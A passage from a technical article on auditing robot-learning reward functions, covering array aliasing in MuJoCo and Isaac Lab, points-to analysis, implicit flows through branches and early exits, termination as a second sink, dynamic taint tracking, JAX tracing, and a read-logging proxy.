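NumPy's indexing rules make the difference hard to spot. `data.qpos[7:10]` is a view of the simulator's memory, but `data.qpos[[7, 8, 9]]` is a copy. `data.qpos[7]` is a plain number that later steps won't change, so a designer who happened to save it would have got the right reward by luck. With a two-dimensional array such as `data.xpos`, a single index gives a view of a whole row.

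A reward can also read the right variables at the wrong time without any aliasing. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023) for a collection of robot environments describe this fault in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks to a goal in a maze. In the mode that sets a new goal after each success, the environment moved the goal before computing the reward, so the reward was always zero, even when the robot had reached the goal. The corrected version computes the reward first.

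### Writing through a second name

Aliasing also lets code change a variable without mentioning it. Suppose a logging function runs just before the reward and contains these lines:

```python
p = data.qpos[7:10]
p -= bin_pos                # block's position relative to the bin
```

The operator `-=` writes its result into the existing array, which belongs to the simulator. If the block starts at x = 0.50 and the bin is at x = 0.80, the simulator's stored position for the block becomes x = −0.30. A reward that measures the distance from block to bin along x then computes 1.10 metres instead of 0.30, and the next physics step starts with the block in the wrong place. The line `p = p - bin_pos` would have left the simulator's array unchanged, because it creates a new one.

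A tool that tracks variables by name records a flow from `bin_pos` into `p` but none into `qpos`, so the reward's label is incomplete. The missing flow matters most when the value written comes from something the policy controls. Joern does not track aliases, so it can miss flows this way.

Some writes of this kind are deliberate. In MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, the environment randomises the robot's starting position by writing noise into `qpos[:]`. In one mode, MuJoCo's interactive viewer also applies the user's mouse drags to the same `data` object that the training program uses, so a researcher who drags the block while watching a run can change the reward.

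### Points-to analysis

To find aliases without running the program, a tool can use points-to analysis. It computes a points-to set for each variable, written pts(x), which lists the pieces of memory that x may refer to. The steps are these:

1. Give a name to each place where the program allocates memory. Here, Q is the buffer behind `data.qpos`.
2. Turn each statement into a constraint on the points-to sets.
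3. Enlarge the sets until every constraint holds.
4. Report two variables as possible aliases if their sets overlap.

Reichenbach, in *Pointer Analysis 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives the basic constraints. If x receives newly allocated memory, that memory belongs to pts(x). If the statement is x = y, then pts(x) ⊇ pts(y). Applied to the progress reward, with its two possible first lines side by side, they give the following:

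| Statement | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `q = data.qpos` | pts(q) ⊇ {Q} | {Q} |
| `start = q[7:10]` | pts(start) ⊇ pts(q) | {Q} |
| `saved = q[7:10].copy()` | pts(saved) ⊇ {C}, where C is new memory | {C} |

`mj_step` writes to Q, so it can change `start` but not `saved`. The tool needs a model of NumPy to distinguish the two. A slice creates a new Python object, so a tool that treated each object as separate memory would miss the change to `start`. The tool also needs a hand-written model of `mj_step`, which is native code.

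The constraint pts(x) ⊇ pts(y) works in one direction only. Whatever y may refer to, x may refer to as well, but not the reverse. Lars Ole Andersen proposed this inclusion-based method in 1994. Bjarne Steensgaard's method of 1996, which is unification-based, treats the assignment as an equation instead and merges the two sets. The difference shows up in a fragment that chooses which object to highlight on the screen:

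```python
shown = block
if show_marker:
    shown = marker
```

Suppose `block` refers to a buffer B and `marker` to a separate buffer M.

| | pts(block) | pts(marker) | pts(shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen | {B} | {M} | {B, M} |
| Steensgaard | {B, M} | {B, M} | {B, M} |

Under Steensgaard's method, a reward that reads only the block appears to read the marker too, because of unrelated display code. But the method is faster. According to slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Andersen's running time is proportional to the cube of the program's size in the worst case, while Steensgaard's is almost proportional to the size itself. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pointer Analysis*, Steensgaard's method is practical for programs with millions of lines. Foster (2000) likewise describes a choice between equations for efficiency and inclusions for precision. Reward code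 is seldom longer than a few hundred lines, so there is little reason to give up Andersen's precision unless the auditor also wants to analyse the physics engine.

Both methods ignore the order of statements. If the fragment had no `if` and always ended with `shown = marker`, they would still report that `shown` might refer to the block. A flow-sensitive analysis follows the order and would report only the marker. According to slides from Lund University, this is possible but takes a lot of computation.

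Order also matters when the program overwrites something. A reward function might reuse a scratch array:

```python
buf[:] = sim.gripper_force
buf[:] = data.qpos[7:10]
r = buf[0]
```

The second line replaces everything the first one wrote, so the reward depends on `qpos` and not on the force. If the tool can identify exactly which memory `buf` refers to, it can replace the old label with the new one, which is called a strong update. If `buf` might refer to either of two arrays, the tool has to make a weak update, which adds the new label to both arrays and keeps their old labels. The reward's label then becomes {`gripper_force`, `qpos`}, which wrongly includes `gripper_force`. A strong update also requires the write to cover all the memory that carries the label. Writing to `buf[0]` alone would leave the force in the other two entries.

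### One array for the arm, the block and the marker

Points-to analyses also differ in how finely they divide memory. According to the Wisconsin slides, the early algorithms treated each structure or array as one location. This would work badly for MuJoCo, where nearly everything is a field of `data`. The training program writes the policy's motor commands into `data.ctrl` at every step, so an analysis that didn't separate the fields would report that any reward reading `data.qpos` reads those commands directly. An analysis that separates the fields is called field-sensitive.

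Separating the fields still leaves `qpos` as a single location. If the marker can move freely, like the block, the array in the robot example has 21 entries:

| Entries | Contents | How the policy observes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | the arm's joint angles | directly |
| 7–13 | the block's position (3 numbers) and orientation (4) | only as it appears in the camera image |
| 14–20 | the marker's position and orientation | only as it appears in the camera image |

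If the analysis treats the array as a single cell, a reward based on the joint angles and a reward based on the block have the same label, {`qpos`}. The label covers both the angles, which the policy observes, and the block's exact pose, which it doesn't, so the auditor can't tell whether the reward reads privileged state. The auditor also can't tell whether the reward reads the marker, which the arm can push.

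An index-sensitive analysis tracks array entries separately, so it can distinguish `qpos[7:10]` from `qpos[14:17]`. If the program calculates the index, however, the tool may have to treat it as possibly referring to any entry. MuJoCo makes this easier because, when it compiles a model, it gives every named object a fixed number that locates the object's data in the arrays. An auditor can therefore load the model once, print which entries belong to which joint, and give the tool that table.

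The same table helps with access by name. If the block's joint is named `block_free`, then `data.joint("block_free").qpos`, `data.jnt("block_free").qpos` and `data.qpos[7:14]` all refer to the same seven numbers. A text search for `qpos[7` would find only the last. A tool can translate a fixed name into a range of entries, but some code selects objects by pattern. An example in MuJoCo's manual collects the positions of all shapes with "torso" in their name. If a reward did this, adding a shape called "torso_cover" to the model file would change the reward's read set even if its code stayed the same.

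### Shared environments and GPU tensors

Whole environments can have several names too. Training programs often put an environment inside a wrapper, an object that adds some behaviour and passes everything else on to the original:

```python
train_env = ScaleReward(base_env)
watch_env = RecordVideo(base_env)
```

These are two wrappers around one simulation. If the program calls `watch_env.reset()` to record a video, the block jumps back to its starting position in the middle of a training episode, and the next reward reflects the jump. A points-to analysis can detect this because both wrappers refer to `base_env`.

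It can also raise a false alarm in the reverse case, when several pieces of memory share one name. If a function `make_env()` creates a new environment at each call, an analysis that names memory by the line that allocates it will give all these environments the same name. A context-sensitive analysis distinguishes the calls. Notes from the University of Washington give the example of a function that returns its argument. Without context sensitivity, what one caller passes in appears to be returned to every other caller. If a loop creates a thousand environments with one call, even a context-sensitive tool will usually merge them, and it must then use weak updates for all of them.

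GPU simulators use one large array for thousands of robots. In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, the joint positions form a table with one row per simulated robot and one column per joint. According to Isaac Lab's *Working with ProxyArray*, version 3.0 gives access to this memory both as an array for NVIDIA's Warp library and as a tensor for PyTorch. Both use the same memory, so a write through one appears in the other.

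How long a saved tensor keeps its old values depends on the physics engine. Isaac Lab documents two engines, Newton and PhysX. With Newton, the simulation refreshes the memory at every step. With PhysX, Isaac Lab fetches new data only when some code first reads a property after a step. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_physx.assets.articulation.articulation_data* adds that the memory stays at the same address throughout. So it seems that a saved tensor can hold the old positions after a step until other code, perhaps a logging function, reads the same property, which means that adding a log line could change the reward. Newton may also allocate new memory during a full reset, and Isaac Lab warns that an old tensor may then point to stale or freed memory.

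Upgrades can also turn a copy into a view. The 2024 code in Isaac Lab's *Source code for omni.isaac.lab.assets.articulation.articulation_data* cloned the pose of a robot's base when reading it from PhysX, but the 3.0 code returns a view. A progress reward that relied on the old behaviour could become zero after the upgrade, so this part of an audit is worth repeating for each new version.

### Derived fields that lag behind

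Two fields can describe the same object without sharing memory. In MuJoCo, the engine computes `xpos`, the global position of each body, from the joint positions in `qpos`. They are separate arrays and usually disagree slightly after a step. MuJoCo's *Simulation* explains that `mj_step` first calls `mj_forward`, which computes the derived quantities and accelerations from the current state, and then advances the state. So when `mj_step` returns, `qpos` is new but `xpos` still describes the state before the advance.

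In the progress example, the block moves 0.0015 metres in each of the twenty time steps if its speed is constant. After the call, its x position is 0.5300 in `qpos` and 0.5285 in `xpos`. A reward that saved the starting position from `qpos` and took the final position from `xpos` would be 0.0285 instead of 0.03. Taking both from `xpos`, and copying the starting value, would give 0.03 if the block was already moving at that speed, because both readings would lag by the same amount.

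Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning environments, had this lag for years. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, lists the correction among the changes in version 5 of its MuJoCo environments. Some of the information reported alongside the reward, including the robot's x and y positions and its distance from the origin, came from `xpos`, so it was one `mj_step` behind `qpos`. A reward that a researcher computed from these fields would have had the same lag.

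Contacts between objects are also derived data. If `contact_flag` comes from MuJoCo's contact list and `block_pos` from `qpos`, the robot arm's reward combines a contact from one moment with a position from the next. At 2 milliseconds per step, this hardly matters during ordinary motion, but it matters a good deal when code moves an object directly, such as when a reset puts the block back on the table. `xpos` can then be wrong by half a metre until something calls `mj_forward`, which is why MushroomRL's environment calls it right after adding its noise.

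Isaac Lab's Newton code handles this automatically. In *Source code for isaaclab_newton.assets.articulation.articulation_data*, a direct write to the joints sets a timestamp to −1, and the next read of a body's pose triggers a recalculation. Other derived quantities, such as the velocity of the robot's base, have a similar timestamp check. The check is Python code, so it is skipped when a program records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it without Python for speed. Isaac Lab therefore marks those properties as unsafe to record and recommends computing them from the basic data.

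A derived field can also contain only zeros. The GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* describes how, under MuJoCo 2.0, the contact forces in two of the standard environments were always zero, so the reward differed from that in earlier versions. Here too, the fault was not visible from the list of fields in the reward code.

MuJoCo's documentation lists the basic fields in `data`, such as positions, velocities, time and motor commands, and states that everything else in `data` is a function of them. An auditor can therefore trace any derived field back to that short list and record when the field was calculated.

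### Copies and snapshots

The simplest repair is to copy a value when saving it. In May 2023, the Farama Foundation changed its robotics environments so that the functions that return `qpos` and the corresponding velocities return copies. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.assets.articulation.articulation_data* clones the joint velocities before storing them for comparison with the next step's, the same calculation a progress reward uses. The copies take little memory if the program copies only what it needs. The block's three coordinates for 4,096 simulated robots, at four bytes per number, take up 48 kilobytes.

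A read-only view uses fewer resources than a copy and prevents the reward function from writing to the simulator, but its values still change at the next step. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim, the simulator that Isaac Lab was built around, describe two functions for some sensors, one that returns a live read-only view and another that returns a snapshot belonging to the caller. MuJoCo-rs' *Attribute views* describes an interface for the Rust language in which a program needs exclusive access to the simulation data to write to it. Rust's rules should then make the compiler reject code that keeps a read-only view across a step, which would catch the faulty progress reward before it ran.

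Scattered copies are easy to forget, so a more reliable arrangement is to copy everything the reward needs at one fixed point in each step:

```python
mujoco.mj_step(model, data, nstep=20)
mujoco.mj_forward(model, data)           # update the derived fields
now = Snapshot(
    contact_flag=bool(sim.contact_flag),
    block_pos=data.body("block").xpos.copy(),
    marker_pos=data.body("marker").xpos.copy(),
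    deliveries=int(sim.deliveries),
)
r = reward(before, now)
before = now
```

The call to `mj_forward` updates `xpos` to match `qpos`. It performs most of the computation in a time step, so one extra call for every twenty steps adds about 5 percent to the physics computation. The snapshot must be taken before any code that resets the block or changes the goal, or it will repeat AntMaze's mistake. Making the `Snapshot` class read-only stops the reward function from replacing a field but not from writing into an array, so each array needs its own write protection.

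The reward function now receives two snapshots and no reference to the simulator. Unless it uses global variables, it can read only those snapshots, and each value comes from a known time. The progress reward becomes `now.block_pos[0] - before.block_pos[0]`. If a reward needs many derived fields, the program can instead copy MuJoCo's basic state into a second `data` object with `mj_copyState` and run `mj_forward` there. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this is often much faster than copying the whole object, but the reward can then read every field again.

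Converting an old reward function to snapshots can change the rewards it gives. The robot arm's original code rewards a dropped block late, at the gripper's next touch. If the new version compares `now.deliveries` with `before.deliveries` after the same contact check, the delivery bonus is never given, because by the next step both snapshots contain the new count. The designer has to move the bonus ahead of the contact check, so that the delivery is rewarded immediately.

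## Reads that act through branches and early exits

A tool that follows only assignments and arithmetic gives the robot arm's original reward the label {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`}. The most serious omission is the delivery count, which controls the largest term. The tool misses it because the line that adds the bonus, `r = r + 10.0`, adds only a constant. An auditor who relied on the label would have no reason to ask whether the policy can run up the count. To find the counters, the tool needs a rule that connects a condition to the statements it controls.

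### Post-dominance and the scope of a condition

The rule uses the control-flow graph, with one added exit node that every `return` leads to. A statement B post-dominates a statement A if every path from A to the exit passes through B. The immediate post-dominator of a branch is the first such statement after it, where the two sides of the branch rejoin. *Noninterference in Expressive Low-Level Languages* (Aldous, 2017) proves that each branch has only one immediate post-dominator.

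The scope of a condition is the set of statements that can run after the branch and before its immediate post-dominator. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, call this the standard scope and credit it to Denning and Denning. Statements in the scope are control-dependent on the condition, either directly or through another branch, and every value they write receives the condition's label. For an assignment x = f(y, z) inside the scopes of conditions c₁ to cₙ, the rule is:

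L(x) = L(y) ∪ L(z) ∪ L(c₁) ∪ … ∪ L(cₙ)

Returned values follow the same rule. In the robot example, the two sides of the delivery test rejoin at the line that updates `last_deliveries`, so the scope of the test contains only the bonus line. The contact check's `return 0.0` leads straight to the exit, so its two sides rejoin only there, and its scope contains the whole rest of the function.

| Statement | In the scope of | Label of the value |
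|---|---|---|
| `return 0.0` | contact check | {`contact_flag`} |
| `r = 1.0 - distance(...)` | contact check | {`contact_flag`, `block_pos`, `marker_pos`} |
| `r = r + 10.0` | contact check, delivery test | all five variables |
| `sim.last_deliveries = sim.deliveries` | contact check | {`contact_flag`, `deliveries`} |
| `return r` | contact check | all five variables |

The result is the full read set. The fourth row also explains the late reward for a dropped block. The stored count depends on `contact_flag` because the function updates the count only while the gripper touches the block.

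An early return can add a variable to the labels of terms that are not calculated from it. If the designer adds a line at the top that returns 0 when the gripper's force sensor gives an impossible reading, the analysis adds `gripper_force` to the label of every value computed below that line. That is correct for the reward as a whole, but if the function also reports the distance term and the bonus separately, both appear to depend on the force. Computing the terms in a helper function and applying the check afterwards keeps `gripper_force` out of their labels.

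Post-dominance can also end a scope too early when a function calls itself. Aldous gives a Java method that prints either "true" or "not true" depending on a secret value. Execution reaches the same line whatever the secret is, so that line post-dominates the test and the scope ends there. But the method reaches the line in the inner call in one case and in the outer call in the other, and what it prints next depends on which call is running. Aldous fixes this by making each node of the graph a pair: a code location and the number of calls in progress. Reward code that recurses along the links of an arm could need the same fix.

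### Exceptions, loops and short-circuit operators

An exception is a branch without an `if`. Here is a term that rewards closing the gripper, where `gripper_gap` is an ordinary Python number:

```python
try:
    grip = 0.01 / sim.gripper_gap
except ZeroDivisionError:
    grip = 0.0
```

When the gap is exactly zero, the division fails and `grip` receives a constant. That assignment still depends on `gripper_gap`, so the control-flow graph needs an arrow from the division to the `except` line, and that line belongs to the division's scope. Almost any Python statement can raise an exception, including an attribute lookup or an array access, so a graph that shows every possible exception has many arrows. A reward audit can leave most of them out, because an uncaught exception stops the training program and leaves no reward to influence. The audit needs the arrows to `except` blocks that let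 training continue, some of which may be in the training program instead of the reward function.

Loops pass on information through the number of times they run:

```python
penalty = 0.0
for _ in sim.contacts:
    penalty = penalty - 0.1
```

The loop gives a penalty of −0.3 for three contacts and −0.5 for five, even though its body doesn't use the contacts. The loop's check for remaining items is a condition that controls the body, so `penalty` receives the label {`contacts`}. A tool that tracks only assignments would give `penalty` no label.

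The operators `and` and `or` also branch implicitly. In `sim.contact_flag and sim.deliveries > 0`, Python skips the comparison if `contact_flag` is false. A static tool can treat the expression as an `if` and give the result both variables' labels. A tool that records the program's attribute lookups will not record a read of `deliveries` on steps where `contact_flag` is false.

A reward function can also choose a value without a branch. The expression `10.0 * (sim.deliveries > sim.last_deliveries)` computes the same bonus by arithmetic, so even an assignment-only tool would find both counters. Such a tool would also find `sim.stage` in a table lookup such as `bonus_table[sim.stage]`, if it passes the index's label to the element. A tool that ignores branches can therefore list different variables for two reward functions that always return the same numbers.

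### Episode termination as a second sink

The learning algorithm tries to increase the total reward over an episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the number of steps. A variable that changes T changes the total even if the reward code never reads it. For example, the designer may want to end the episode when the arm strains too hard:

```python
terminated = sim.max_torque > 50.0
```

If the gripper holds the block 0.2 metres from the marker, the policy earns a reward of 0.8 per step, or 400 over 500 steps. If the torque passes the limit at step 100 and the episode ends, the total is 80. `max_torque` therefore lowers the total by 320, even though it isn't in the reward function's read set.

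The effect could reverse if the designer removed the contact check. With the block 1.5 metres from the marker, the policy would then lose 0.5 per step, or 250 over a full episode. A policy that couldn't bring the block closer would do better by straining the arm to end the episode early.

Many learning algorithms also use the termination flag directly in their arithmetic. They estimate how much reward will follow from a state, written V(s), and adjust the estimate towards a target:

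target = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1, and d is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 if not. With γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 80, a reward of 0.8 gives a target of 80 if the episode continues and 0.8 if it terminates.

The auditor should run the analysis twice, once with the returned reward as the sink and once with the termination flag. Time limits need a separate check because Gymnasium reports them as "truncation" rather than termination. This lets an algorithm still count the reward it expects after the cut-off. If a training program merges the two flags, the step counter also affects the learning target.

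### A health reward that did not depend on health

An audit can also find a missing dependence. Several of Gymnasium's walking robots receive a `healthy_reward` for staying in a normal posture. According to the Farama Foundation, the environments before version 5 gave this reward on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy, and fixing this made learning faster.

In the version 4 code for Ant, a four-legged robot, the fault is in a short-circuit operator:

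```python
float(self.is_healthy or self._terminate_when_unhealthy) * self._healthy_reward
```

`_terminate_when_unhealthy` is a setting, true by default, that ends the episode when the robot becomes unhealthy. When it is on, the expression in brackets is always true, so the robot's health has no effect on this term. The episode still ends when the robot becomes unhealthy, so the robot receives at most one undeserved reward per episode, at the step on which it falls.

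To catch such a fault, the designer can write down each term's expected read set before looking at the actual one. For the health term, the expected set would include the torso's height. A static tool would list the height too, because the code does read it. The mismatch shows up only if the tool treats the setting as fixed at true, or if the auditor varies the height alone and checks whether the term changes. Ant counts as healthy when its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 metres should drop the term to 0, but the version 4 term stays at 1.0.

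The same release corrected a contact cost that had always been 0, another term that lacked an expected read. Version 5 also reports every reward component at each step, so an auditor can compare expected and actual reads for each one.

### Branches that a run does not take

A static analysis covers both sides of a branch, while a dynamic tracker, which attaches labels to values as the program runs, follows only the side that the run takes. When the robot arm drops the block into the bin, the function skips the line that updates `last_deliveries`, so the late bonus depends on the earlier value of `contact_flag`. The tracker misses this dependence because there is no assignment to label. In a run where the gripper is still touching the block, the line executes and the stored count gets the `contact_flag` label. An auditor who combined the labels from both runs would find the dependence.

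Combining runs doesn't always help. This fragment, adapted from an example in Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, computes the delivery bonus in a roundabout way:

```python
r = 10.0
missed = True
if sim.deliveries > sim.last_deliveries:
    missed = False
if missed:
    r = 0.0
return r
```

The tracker in the table follows the scope rule, but only for statements that execute:

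| | New delivery | No new delivery |
|---|---|---|
| `missed` after the first `if` | False, {`deliveries`, `last_deliveries`} | True, ∅ |
| second `if` | skips `r = 0.0` | runs `r = 0.0`, and the condition's label is ∅ |
| returned reward | 10.0, ∅ | 0.0, ∅ |

The reward is 10 or 0 depending on the counters, yet its label is empty in both runs and would be empty in any further run.

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule deals with the problem by stopping the program. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, used the check, which Steve Zdancewic had proposed earlier, to track languages such as JavaScript without any static analysis. If C is the combined label of the conditions in force, an assignment to x may go ahead only if

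C ⊆ L(x)

where L(x) is the label of x before the assignment. In the example, C is {`deliveries`, `last_deliveries`} and the label of `missed` is empty, so the run with a new delivery stops at `missed = False`. The other run finishes with a reward of 0.

The guarantee covers only runs that finish. If two such runs start from states that differ only in labelled variables and return unlabelled rewards, the rewards are equal. Whether a run finishes can depend on the counters, as it does here. A reward function that halts on success is unsuitable for training a robot, but an auditor can use the halt as an alarm because it identifies the line and variables involved.

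The rule also stops harmless programs. If a line between the two `if` statements always set `missed` to True, the counters could no longer affect the reward, but a run with a new delivery would still stop. Austin and Flanagan proposed a more lenient rule called permissive upgrade, which allows the assignment but marks `missed` to show that it might be unlabelled in another run. The program stops only when it uses a marked value in a sensitive operation, such as a condition. Austin and Flanagan proved that any run that finishes under the strict rule also finishes under the lenient one.

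In the original fragment, the lenient rule would still stop a run with a delivery, this time at `if missed`. Annotating that test, which a tool can do automatically, gives its condition the full label in every run, so runs with and without a delivery both finish. Without a delivery, `r = 0.0` executes under a labelled condition, so the returned reward is marked and the auditor can see that something is hidden there.

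Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, argue that when labels can change during a run, a purely dynamic tracker must either miss some flows or reject some programs that a static analysis would accept. For reward code, the easiest way to avoid this is to add a small static pass that lists the variables each branch could assign. The tracker labels all of them after the branch, whichever side ran, so `missed` and `r` have the counters' label in both runs.

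### Arguments over the cost of tracking branches

Many taint tools ignore branches because tracking them produces so many reports. King, Hicks and colleagues measured this problem in *Implicit Flows* using six Java security routines, three for logging in to a server and three for cryptography. They marked passwords and keys as secret and ran JLift, a static tool that tracks explicit and implicit flows. They then checked each alarm by hand and counted it as false if the program could never take the reported path.

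| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 17 | 0 |
| Ordinary branch | 46 | 14 |
| Run-time exception, such as a missing object or a bad array index | 757 | 706 |
| Other exception | 67 | 5 |
| Total | 887 | 725 |

The figures for the last kind of exception are what remains after subtracting the other categories from the study's totals. Of the 162 real leaks, 145 were implicit, so a tool that ignored branches would have missed nine in ten, but it would also have raised none of the 725 false alarms. Nearly all of those false alarms came from exceptions that could not occur, while about 70 percent of the alarms from ordinary branches were real. In Python reward code, an auditor can set most of the impossible exceptions aside for the reason given earlier.

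King and colleagues recommend checking explicit flows first, then ordinary branches, and exceptions last. They also looked at Civitas, a voting system whose programmers had to satisfy this kind of analysis. Its more than 13,000 lines of code included 568 empty handlers for unexpected exceptions, and in 429 of them the programmers had named the exception `imposs`.

Their definition of a real leak, though, includes any violation of noninterference, however little an attacker could learn from it. Auditing a reward function raises the same problem, because taint labels don't record how much a variable affects the reward.

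A tool that ignores branches isn't simply a faulty version of one that tracks them. It can meet an exact standard of its own, as Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, show. They start from an earlier definition by Dennis Volpano, called weak secrecy. Take any run, write down the assignments and outputs it executed, and leave out the branches. The program is secure in this sense if every list obtained this way satisfies noninterference. For a robot-arm step with a new delivery, the list is:

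```python
r = 1.0 - distance(sim.block_pos, sim.marker_pos)
r = r + 10.0
sim.last_deliveries = sim.deliveries
return r
```

This program always adds the ten points, and its result depends only on the two positions. The set {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`} therefore correctly lists the variables the executed arithmetic uses, but it is the wrong answer for an auditor, who needs to know why those lines ran.

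A program can satisfy noninterference but violate weak secrecy, so weak secrecy is not just a looser kind of noninterference. For example, suppose a function takes an integer x, returns x if x is 0, and returns 0 otherwise. It always returns 0, so it satisfies noninterference. But when x is 0, it executes "return x", and that line on its own reveals x, which violates weak secrecy.

Explicit secrecy extends Volpano's idea to languages where assignments are hard to separate from branches. It describes each step of a run as a function that changes the program's memory, and the language designer decides what counts as memory and what counts as control. Schoepe and colleagues mention conditional expressions as an unclear case. In Python, for example, `10.0 if new else 0.0` could be treated as a branch or as an operation on three values. If it is treated as an operation, `new` flows explicitly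 into the result. Schoepe and colleagues proved that simplified versions of several real taint trackers satisfy explicit secrecy, but they did no experiments.

Conflux, a Java tool by Hough and Bell, takes a middle course. They argue that full branch tracking reports too many weak relationships, even when every path is possible. They cite a debugging tool for which it marked almost all of a program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to a failure. Conflux therefore applies three restrictions:

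- It follows a branch only where a value had to equal something specific. Both sides of a true-or-false test qualify, but neither side of `a > b` does.
- It applies the label only to statements that the program can't reach without taking that side of the branch. A check that throws an exception then no longer labels everything up to the end of the function.
- Inside loops, it drops the label if the condition changes from one pass to the next but the assignment does the same thing each time, as `n = n + 1` does.

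Hough and Bell tested the design on 48 text conversions, such as replacing special characters with web codes, using methods from the Java library and seven other projects. Each output character corresponds to a known part of the input, so the correct labels were clear. They scored each policy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed or false labels.

| Policy | Tests with the highest F1, including ties | Tests with false labels |
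|---|---|---|
| Ignore branches | 23 | 0 |
| Track all branches, standard scope | 3 | 45 |
| Track equality tests only, standard scope | 21 | 28 |
| Conflux | 43 | 2 |

Tracking all branches never missed a correct label, but it often gave every output the labels of every input. Conflux missed some correct labels, including all 36 in one test of the Spring Web library. As the inputs grew from 8 to 1,024 units, Conflux's score stayed constant in all but 2 tests, while the score for tracking all branches fell to zero in 45 tests.

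These results don't carry over to rewards. If Conflux's rules were applied to the robot arm's function, they would keep `contact_flag` and drop both counters, because the delivery test uses `>`. Replacing it with `!=` wouldn't help, since the bonus would then be on the unequal side. The loop rule is just as unsuitable:

```python
n = 0
for obj in sim.objects:
    if obj.in_bin:
        n = n + 1
```

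Only the condition, not the assignment, changes with each object, so `n` would not get the label of `in_bin`. A reward for the number of objects in the bin would then seem not to depend on where the objects are.

Hough and Bell designed Conflux for tasks such as debugging, where a long list of weak relationships is useless. An auditor needs to keep weak relationships, because the bonus adds ten points even though many different pairs of counts trigger it. Full branch tracking seems the better choice for reward functions, which are usually short. In the robot example, it adds three variables to the list, and the reward does depend on all three. If a reward calls a lot of helper code and the list gets too long, the auditor can keep every entry and sort the list in the order that King and colleagues recommend.

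### Traced reward functions in JAX

Some newer simulators avoid most of these difficulties because they don't allow ordinary branches on simulator data. Brax and MJX, a version of MuJoCo, both run on JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. JAX compiles a function by tracing it. It calls the function once with placeholders that have a shape and a number type but no values, and it records every operation on them in a graph. If the code reaches `if not s.contact_flag:`, the placeholder has no truth value, and JAX raises an error. The designer has to write the choice as an operation:

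```python
def reward(s):
    new = s.deliveries > s.last_deliveries
    r = 1.0 - jnp.linalg.norm(s.block_pos - s.marker_pos)
    r = r + jnp.where(new, 10.0, 0.0)
    r = jnp.where(s.contact_flag, r, 0.0)
    last = jnp.where(s.contact_flag, s.deliveries, s.last_deliveries)
    return r, last
```

`jnp.where(c, a, b)` gives a if c is true and b if not. In simplified form, the recorded graph contains these operations:

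```text
new    = gt deliveries last_deliveries
bonus  = select_n new 0.0 10.0
total  = add closeness bonus
reward = select_n contact_flag 0.0 total
last   = select_n contact_flag last_deliveries deliveries
```

Each condition is now the first operand of a `select_n`, so the ordinary rule for assignments finds all five variables without post-dominance. The last line shows that the stored count depends on `contact_flag`, a dependence that a dynamic tracker could miss in the original code. JAX arrays can't be changed in place, so the function returns the new count, and there can be no hidden writes through a second name.

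JAX's versions of `if` and `while` are `lax.cond` and `lax.while_loop`. Each appears in the graph as a single operation with smaller graphs inside, and its operands include everything the condition uses. An auditor can print the graph with `jax.make_jaxpr` and trace it backwards from the reward. The termination flag is normally also an array, so the auditor can find its reads the same way.

The graph doesn't record decisions that Python makes during tracing. Suppose the function contains this line, where `config` is an ordinary Python object:

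```python
if config.pay_for_delivery:
    r = r + jnp.where(new, 10.0, 0.0)
```

`config` has a real value at trace time, so Python runs only one branch, and the graph omits the other. With the option off, the delivery counters are missing from the reward's read set, and nothing in the graph shows that another setting would include them. The auditor needs a separate graph for each configuration used in training.

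Values from outside the function's arguments become constants in the same way. If the reward looks up the bin's position in a global variable, JAX copies the numbers into the graph. If the program later moves the bin, the compiled function keeps using the old numbers until JAX traces it again. This happens, for instance, when the shape of the inputs changes, so changing the number of simulated robots could change the reward. The graph can show the old numbers, but not the name of the variable they came from.

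JAX programs can also call back into ordinary Python with `jax.pure_callback`. The graph lists the values passed to the Python function and the shape of its result. If the function also reads a counter from a global object, that read is missing from the graph, so the auditor has to analyse the function's source code separately.

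## Tracking reads while the simulator runs

Running a program can show which variables it reads when the source code leaves this unclear. If `target` is `"block"` when Python executes `getattr(sim, target + "_pos")`, a tracker can record that the program read `block_pos`. But the record covers only the steps that ran. An auditor can log the fields the reward function reads, attach labels to the values it computes, or change one variable and see whether the reward changes. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it but takes more work.

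### Logging every field the reward reads

An access log needs a proxy, which is an object that passes every request on to another object. This one also writes down the names:

```python
class ReadLog:
    def __init__(self, target):
        object.__setattr__(self, "_target", target)
        object.__setattr__(self, "_names", set())
    def __getattr__(self, name):
        self._names.add(name)
        return getattr(self._target, name)
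    def __setattr__(self, name, value):
        setattr(self._target, name, value)
```

The auditor then does the following:

1. Create the proxy with `log = ReadLog(sim)`.
2. Call `reward(log)` instead of `reward(sim)`.
3. After each call, save the names in `log._names` and empty the set.
4. After many steps, combine the sets and count how often each name appeared.

The class needs its last method because the robot arm's reward function writes to `last_deliveries`. Without that method, the new count would go into the proxy instead of the simulator. Later calls would read the count from the proxy, and the log would no longer list `last_deliveries` as a read.

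The log contains only `contact_flag` when the gripper is away from the block, and all five variables when the gripper touches it. A program can't test a variable without reading it, so the log includes variables used only in conditions, which an assignment-only tracker misses. If every read goes through the proxy, and the function uses no random numbers or outside data, the log is complete for that step, meaning that any other state with the same values in the logged fields would give the same reward.

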